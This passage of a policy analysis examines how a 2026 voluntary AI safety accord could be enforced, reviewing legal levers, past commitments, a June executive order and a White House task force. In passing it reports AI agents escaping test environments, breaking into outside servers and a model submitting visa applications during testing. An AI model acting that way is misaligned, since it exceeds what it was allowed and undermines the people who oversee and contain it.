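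The dates help separate the accord's effects from those of the incidents. The idea for the accord came out of the state dinner on 24 September, after the August pause, the new monitoring, the alignment test for Astra and the start of the September pause. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while the draft accord was circulating, but it cited safety concerns and had already been slowing its work for weeks.

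The controls that OpenAI described in November came after the signing, but the company linked them to the July break-in, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had learned from the break-in that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. This explanation is convincing because the new barriers address the weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had found.

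The accord more plausibly influenced OpenAI and Anthropic's decisions to bring in outside assessors, because both companies cited it. However, Amodei and Altman had made their promises earlier in September. The accord may have made it harder for them to back out or delay, but that is difficult to show.

By the end of September, neither Nvidia nor SpaceX had acknowledged a break-in by its own models. If either set up a safety committee or hired an auditor, the accord would therefore be a more likely cause than it is at OpenAI.

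## What could make companies keep a promise without penalties

If SpaceX or Nvidia never hires an auditor, the accord gives nobody the power to punish it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that the companies ought to keep their word but nobody has agreed to make them. Duball noted that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump listed agencies that would deal with people who use AI for harm, but he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which is best placed to pursue a broken public promise. The FBI can investigate hacking, but running an AI company without an auditor is not a crime.

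The companies may still have reasons to comply. A purely self-interested company would keep its promise when

*d* × *L* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of keeping the promise, *L* is what the company would lose if outsiders found out it had broken the promise, and *d* is the chance that they would find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper monitoring and audits cost $50 million a year, and that outsiders have a 5% chance of finding out if a company skimps on them. The company would be deterred only if it stood to lose more than $1 billion. If the chance were 50%, a loss of just over $100 million would be enough. Some of the signatories' leaders clearly worry about AI and would spend the money anyway, but a promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it. The accord does little to raise *d*, because the auditors' reports go only to directors.

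### Deceiving customers

American law bans deceptive business practices, and some lawyers think this covers voluntary AI promises. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued this four days after seven companies made an earlier set of promises at the White House. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even one made in a blog post. It had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for handling Europeans' data. It considers the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute. State attorneys general have almost identical powers.

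That argument was about the 2023 promises, and no regulator appears to have applied it to the accord. One difficulty is that liability for deception ordinarily requires a material promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, as the International Center for Law & Economics pointed out in comments on a different FTC proposal. A promise is material if it could affect what people choose to buy, and few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of a board committee. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that told hospitals an independent auditor had checked its models when none had.

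Even then, the penalty might be small. The FTC usually gets an order telling a company to stop after a first deception, and it can seek large fines if the company breaks that order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012, about four hours of its revenue that year, for breaking such an order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

The FTC may also be reluctant to act now. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to review investigations and seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found in August that the agency was still pursuing false claims about AI products, while cutting back on cases about what the products can do. A lie about an audit would be closer to the first kind of case.

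State attorneys general do not answer to Trump, which makes them the more credible threat. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is general, but it shows that company lawyers treat a voluntary promise as a legal risk. Unfortunately, a company can reduce that risk by promising less instead of doing more.

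### Misleading investors

Securities law bans companies from misleading investors about anything important to the value of their shares. Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and Anthropic has filed to go public. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. But the ban also covers private share sales, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

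In 2022 the SEC sued the Brazilian mining company Vale, alleging that it had manipulated safety audits of its dams and misled investors about how safe they were. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million. If an AI company hid test results from its auditor and then told shareholders that the auditor was satisfied, the SEC could make much the same allegation.

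Anthropic is the most exposed to such a case because it is about to sell shares to the public. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The possible losses are also far larger than any FTC fine. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost its owners $20 billion. Even if the chance of being caught were only 5%, the expected loss would be $1 billion, far more than the hypothetical $50 million cost of audits.

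However, securities law protects investors from surprises, and a company can avoid surprising them by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of catastrophic risks, so a shareholder would find it hard to claim later that they weren't warned. Vague statements about caring for safety rarely lead to liability either, because courts assume that investors ignore them. And breaking the promise would lower a company's share price only if investors cared, and they might welcome the news that it had released a profitable model before its auditor was finished.

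### Federal contracts

The government could make the promise binding right away for any company that wants its business by writing the four layers into federal contracts. A supplier that falsely certified that it had an auditor could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle claims under the Act that it had sold federal agencies machines with weak cybersecurity.

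Government purchasing could put strong pressure on companies to keep their promises, but at present it puts hardly any. The Trump administration already attaches conditions when it buys AI. An executive order bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). A national security memorandum from June 2026 has provisions on control over suppliers and accountability in contracts, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). But no contract clause backs the accord. Agencies would also hesitate to drop one of the few companies that can supply a frontier model, particularly if their staff already use it every day.

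### Lawsuits after an accident

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, thinks the courts should be mainly responsible for holding AI companies to account. Two weeks before the signing, he argued that AI companies should face product liability rather than need official approval for their models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). After the signing, he said that existing laws would punish companies that neglect safety. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

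In one such case, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The case, which does not depend on the accord, rests on California's law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though its agents acted on their own.

The accord could matter in a later negligence case, where a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. The signatories have called their four layers critical to everyone's safety, and a victim's lawyer would surely quote that to the jury if a signatory had skipped one. The lawyer might also use it against Microsoft or Amazon, which did not sign. In a famous American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have learned about by radio. The judges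 held the tugs' owner responsible because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time had none.

Liability therefore gives companies a real reason to prevent medium-sized accidents. It works badly for small ones, because a firm that loses a list of passwords may never discover who took it, or may find that suing costs more than the loss. It works worst for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra.

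### Customers, employees and rivals

"Safety is how trust is earned," Jensen Huang said on the day of the signing. This is true of customers who can check how safe a product is. Banks already ask the companies that store their data for independent security reports, and they could also ask AI companies for their auditors' reports. If a few large customers insisted, an AI company would have a commercial reason to get a good report. A person paying $20 a month has no such influence. Customers also notice mainly the faults that affect them, so someone whose agent is excellent at spreadsheets may not notice that it broke into a stranger's server.

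Employees are much better informed, and they can speak out or quit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings, which became a serious problem for the company only when The New York Times published them. Employees who own shares also lose money if a scandal lowers the share price.

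Employees of AI companies can be very powerful when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The accord needs its board committees to be able to overrule a chief executive, and in this case employees stopped independent directors from doing so.

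Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they cannot see inside one another's computers. Most have also had break-ins, so a company that accused a rival could expect to have its own brought up. Nvidia has the most leverage because it supplies chips to other signatories, but it would lose sales by withholding them.

Antitrust law could become a problem if several signatories agreed to punish another one. Altman thinks the companies need an exemption for joint safety work, but Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for it than the debate over an exemption suggests. Writing shared test methods is probably well within the law, but agreeing to cut off a competitor is much riskier.

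### The threat of a law

Industries often regulate themselves because they expect the government will do it if they don't. American video game companies set up a ratings board in 1994 after senators threatened to have the government rate games. For years shops ignored the ratings. When the FTC sent teenagers to buy games rated for people over 17 in 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The agency repeated the test and published the results, and by 2011 the figure was 13%. So a voluntary system can work, at least when an outsider measures compliance and legislators are still paying attention.

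The threat of a federal AI law was weak when the accord was signed. Trump opposed one, Congress was deadlocked, and Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The midterm elections five weeks later changed that. Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 seats in the House and 55 of the 100 in the Senate, by WilmerHale's count, after candidates from both parties had campaigned on concerns about AI. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

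But Congress can investigate without passing a new law, and a president can't veto a subpoena. From January, the new majorities can demand documents and call witnesses, and WilmerHale expects them to ask how AI companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A committee could ask all six signatories for their auditors' reports, or for proof that they have an auditor. Lying to Congress is a crime, so a false answer would carry a penalty, which the accord lacks. Such inquiries could do more than anything else now expected to raise the chance that a broken promise is discovered.

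### What companies promised in 2023

The White House has obtained promises from AI companies before. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never did.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, and to share information about risks with each other and governments. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

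The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so when the companies signed, it covered nothing the public could use. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version settled the most disputed question, which was whether to let anyone download a model. The companies said they would release weights "only when intended", but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement did not explain how they would decide. The accord's promise about "unintended" hacking has a similar weakness, because in both cases the company decides what it intended.

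### How well they kept those promises

The most thorough check came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments, so even people who had studied them closely could not always tell what would count as keeping them.

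The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%. Five of the six companies that signed the accord were in the study:

| Accord signatory | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign in 2023 | None |

These five averaged 71%, well above the rest, which is mildly encouraging for the accord, but the detailed results are less so. Companies did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with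 the government.

One indicator is especially relevant to the accord, which calls on each company to "empower" an internal review team. It covered the companies' 2023 promise to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, did not.

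By contrast, all 16 companies published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that describes its model's abilities is also advertising it. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the companies made no models of that kind and so had little or nothing to do. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

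These scores measure published evidence, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company may guard its weights well but not publish how, since a detailed description would help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company can also earn points by describing a practice it follows badly, because the researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside tests. They also gave credit for helpful steps even when the company did other things that undermined those steps.

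The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, OpenAI might have earned much of its 83% without signing.

The study's evidence stops at the end of 2024. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and test results. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses this as an example of how hard it is for the public to check compliance. Google published a card a few weeks later and faced no penalty for the delay, because the commitments contained none.

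### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 produced a clearer result because they asked for a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twenty organisations eventually agreed to them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had a framework by the summit. xAI published only a draft that February and planned to revise it within three months, but took until August.

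That is a fairly good record for a promise without penalties. Anyone could see whether a framework existed, and journalists and campaigners could name the companies that were late. It is harder to tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. By the Paris summit, the governments that had asked for the frameworks were talking more about AI's benefits than its risks.

In March 2026 seven technology companies also promised the current White House that they would pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need, so that households would not have to. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) called the pledge's enforceability "unclear". Six months later residents were still complaining about their bills, and Trump was announcing new promises on energy costs. The companies had not persuaded people that they were keeping the pledge, though this does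 not prove that they broke it, since a power plant takes years to build.

The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

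The alerts go further than anything in the accord. But Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China. Alerts from Google and Meta would have been useful after the summer's break-ins, though the companies may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the alerts. Companies can choose which voluntary promises to join, so the company that most needs a particular duty may not accept it.

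### The case for self-policing

A voluntary pact has the advantage of speed. The executives went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in five days. Congress has been debating AI for years, and Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's own task force. A law written in 2024 might well have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents that break out of test environments.

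Trump said that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Sacks went further, calling the fear of AI "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Although the companies know their models best, METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can understand a good deal when a company lets them in. The models' complexity is therefore a better reason to give outsiders access than to leave them out.

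The flexibility argument is stronger. Narayanan pointed out that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as capability. Wang and colleagues, although critical of the 2023 commitments, agree that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and aim for more than minimizing legal risk. For example, OpenAI built its monitoring from August within weeks, and no regulator would have known in July to demand it.

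### The case against

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". He told the Associated Press that the consequences of incidents like the summer's break-ins will grow as models improve. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Barack Obama, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders.

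Alex Pascal, the former Biden official, made the broadest objection. He thinks AI developers are racing each other into unsafe decisions while the American public suffers the consequences, and that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race can change this. The race seriously undermines any voluntary promise, because a careful company spends money on safeguards while its rivals move ahead. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A single careless competitor could weaken any promise with that exception.

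Some signatories don't claim that self-policing is enough. After Trump's June order on voluntary government reviews, OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations and wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments", according to the law firm Haug Partners. OpenAI has mixed interests here, because a rule that binds everyone would also bind its competitors. But OpenAI's argument also applies to the accord, which it signed less than four months later.

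### What the record supports

Companies have mostly kept promises that were specific, cheap and easy for outsiders to check, such as publishing a safety framework by a given month. As far as anyone can tell, they have done worst on promises that cost money and that outsiders can't check, such as guarding weights. Most of the accord's measures are of the second kind. Outsiders can't see whether a review team has real authority or whether a board committee reads what it receives. The exception is the external audit, which outsiders can see if the company lets the auditor publish its findings.

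This does not prove that binding rules would work better. Wang and colleagues found little evidence comparing binding rules with voluntary commitments, because both are so new, and a badly written law can produce paperwork instead of safety. Companies can also take expensive precautions without a legal order. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable training twice in 2026, but it did so after its own models had caused serious incidents, and a safeguard that takes effect only after an incident is of little use against a catastrophe.

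The study recommends that each company publish a report, six months after making a promise, on what it has done to keep the promise and what it would have done anyway. This modest improvement would suit the accord well, and the companies' reports would be due on 29 March 2027. They would take little work to produce, and a company with nothing to report would find that hard to explain.

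## The government's role through pre-release review and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord gives the federal government no task, but the government has become involved in two ways. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show their most capable models to federal agencies before releasing them. In October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report incidents. In December, the task force and the six signatories agreed on the accord's first deadlines.

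### What the June order does

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners, such as banks and big technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

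A hospital's technicians can use such a model to find and repair holes in their systems, but criminals can use it to find the same holes. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tries to give the defenders a head start. It sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides this using classified tests of how well the model can hack.
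2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The order gives little detail on what officials do with a model during the 30 days, but other sections suggest the main uses. The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that finds and confirms software flaws and helps distribute fixes. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

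O'Brien describes the 30 days as a review before public release, but under the order the period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. If the partners then had the model for six weeks before the public did, the government could have access to it about ten weeks before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government a model the day before its partners got it and still be taking part.

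The order does not let officials block a release, and it rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence. It also covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers, or to one that merely deceived its makers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded within days that AI safety was not the centrepiece of the policy.

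### How 90 days became 30

A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed the 30-day version without a ceremony.

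The only other notable difference BGR found between the two versions was that the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that White House officials had split into three camps. Sacks wanted as little interference as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models, which is roughly what the order sets up.

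Thirty days is probably enough to measure how well a model hacks, but it is a short time to fix the flaws the model finds, since someone has to write each fix and thousands of organisations then have to install it. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a 90-day wait would have given them a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

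### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to design within 60 days. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), a White House official said in early August that the agencies had met the deadline, but the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that by September even those companies were largely working from memory.

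Sources described some of the framework's contents to reporters. It covers closed models, which stay on their developer's computers, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and doesn't restrict them after release. During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

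Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to give defenders a head start. Nobody can recall an open model after people download it, so if one were good enough at hacking to be a threat, it would be the model defenders most needed to see early. But the best open models are currently some months behind the best closed ones, so defenders may get their warning from the closed models anyway.

The Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that outsiders would not learn which companies take part, what criteria officials apply or how they choose trusted partners. Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy about the criteria is much harder to justify, because a company that officials had treated unfairly would struggle to show it, as would a rival that suspected favouritism. The framework was still secret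 on 13 October, two weeks after the accord, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether a company may also share its models with foreign governments.

### Voluntary review under pressure

The order does not penalize companies for staying out. But those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

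In June the government showed that it could apply far more pressure than that. Before agencies had designed the framework, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, which kept them from the public, the trade publication PYMNTS reported. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI did this under pressure and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

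Two groups that usually disagree about technology policy concluded that the framework was not truly voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the result as involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" run without the experts it needed.

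The critics are right about June, although the order itself creates no licence. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president has no obvious legal power to make a company submit a model, so compulsory review would need Congress. Export law, however, controls who may receive a technology. The government can use it to make releasing a model so difficult that the company would rather cooperate, even though it may be unable to demand the model directly.

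The accord also has no penalties, but a company that ignored it could find officials less helpful over an export licence or a contract, even though neither has anything to do with auditors. Such pressure might well work, but it depends on which companies the administration likes, and a company singled out would have nothing in writing to appeal to. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warned in June that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is fighting. He named Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

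### The gap between the order and the accord

None of the published accounts of the accord mentions the June order. The two arrangements overlap very little.

| | June order | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with advanced hacking ability | Frontier models, without a definition |
| Who decides which models count | The NSA's director | Each company |
| Stage | Shortly before release to partners | Training and deployment |
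| Dangers | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and alignment |
| Who gets the findings | Federal agencies | The company's board committee |

A company could therefore comply fully with the accord without showing the government a model, and it could go through the government's review without having an auditor. Neither arrangement requires the NSA to share its test results with an auditor, although an auditor checking a company's hacking safeguards would want to see them.

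The summer's break-ins happened in this gap. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted customers on 26 June, and nine days later it was treating its own agents' escape as a security incident. Vetting customers did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol during a test, and the other model involved was unreleased and might have been months away from any government review.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump talked about a committee of around ten people. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*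 (2026). Trump said the group would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies.

The Force has no legal powers of its own, but some of its leaders do. Ferguson's agency could investigate a signatory that lied to its customers about having an auditor, and Michael's department is a major buyer of AI. Clayton chaired the SEC, the stock market regulator, from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising auditors and working with an industry that partly regulates itself.

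The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period in which it must work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027, though it would end on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026) says the Force is expected to report on AI's risks and government oversight.

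At the same meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons; and "model control and accountability". The summer's incidents fall under the third area, where the June order offers the least.

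The White House said the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton told CNBC the next day that the meeting had been "very good" and built on the accord. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Their job includes asking the companies about their progress, a role that the accord's text does not create.

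### Visa applications and the demand for reports

The Force took its first action before it had a charter. It was responding to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Submitting a government form is very different from breaking into a server, but the accord's hacking clause also promises that models will not "access" systems in unintended ways. The clause may therefore cover the applications, which Anthropic presumably did not intend.

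The Force's four leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). This goes well beyond the accord, under which a company doesn't have to disclose an incident to anyone outside its staff and directors. It also goes beyond the August framework, which Axios found had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release.

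The published accounts give no deadline for reporting an incident. Other industries have exact deadlines. American banks, for example, must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. Without such a limit, OpenAI could spend three weeks finding out what its agents had done and still argue that it reported the incident promptly, while the Force could accuse it of delay after three days.

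The threatening tone could also work against the Force. Companies know about most incidents before anyone else does, and they will hide more of them if each report leads to punishment. American aviation deals with this by letting pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. Anthropic may be especially wary because a Pentagon official is building the system that would receive its reports, and the company was fighting the Pentagon over a contract in the spring.

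A rule could set heavy penalties for concealing an incident and light ones for reporting it honestly. The Force's warning is somewhat similar, because it concentrates on how companies behave after an incident. But it does not offer leniency to a company that comes forward quickly, or ensure that the owner of the affected system finds out. In the hypothetical freight firm case, the government would now learn about the stolen passwords, but the firm still might not.

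### The deadlines of 3 December

Representatives of the six signatories met the Force on Thursday 3 December. All four of the Force's leaders attended, along with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. That evening the White House published a set of commitments on X. Stan gives the dates, which apply to all six companies.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
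| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal review team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the directors' independent committee to check whether the company is complying | Board committee |

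The year-end work also includes roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The article does not mention chemical threats, the third danger that the accord names.

Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does, mainly because a dated promise is much easier to check. From 1 January, for example, a journalist or senator can ask for the name of Nvidia's auditor, whereas before December nobody could say the company was late in hiring one. Companies met most of the dated promises they made in Seoul, so the six will probably meet these too.

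The dates are less demanding than they look, though. The News International writes that companies "must" meet them. But according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the White House called them commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet. A company only has to hire an auditor by December 31. There is no deadline for the auditor to start work, finish it or publish anything, or for the company to have all its safeguards running.

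The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Each company hires its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum standards for its controls. A good auditor could use that month to push for stricter standards, rather than wait to find out what to check as a timid one could. The board committee may hold its first meeting without an auditor's report, since no audit has to be finished by the end of January. The companies' standards are due 12 days before the Force's 120 days run out, so the companies may have to write them without knowing what the government has concluded about the risks.

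The December list also subtly changes the internal team's job. Under the accord, the team checks whether the controls work, but under the list it monitors the models' safety, which is closer to running the controls than to reviewing them. A company could therefore meet the deadline by renaming its existing monitoring staff, without adding separate reviewers. This loophole matters more for Nvidia and SpaceX, because OpenAI and Anthropic already have separate reviewers.

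OpenAI and Anthropic also had outside assessors in place or under contract by December. For them, meeting the auditor deadline may require little more than telling the White House about existing arrangements. It is a bigger step for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had four weeks that included Christmas to find a qualified auditor. A company in a hurry might choose a large consulting firm that can start immediately over a small specialist that knows how to test a model.

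On the same occasion, after days of speculation about a breakthrough, the Force and the companies jointly said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. They may well be right, but it is slightly uncomfortable for officials who are supposed to oversee an industry to issue reassurances with it, particularly when the public cannot see the evidence. If the Force later has to tell people that one of the six companies is hiding a danger, it will help if the Force has kept some distance from them.

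### Could the industry police itself by law?

Faisal reports that the Force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on AI safety. The Forum can help its members write shared standards, but it cannot make a company follow them. Congress could give that power to the Forum or to a new body, making it a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

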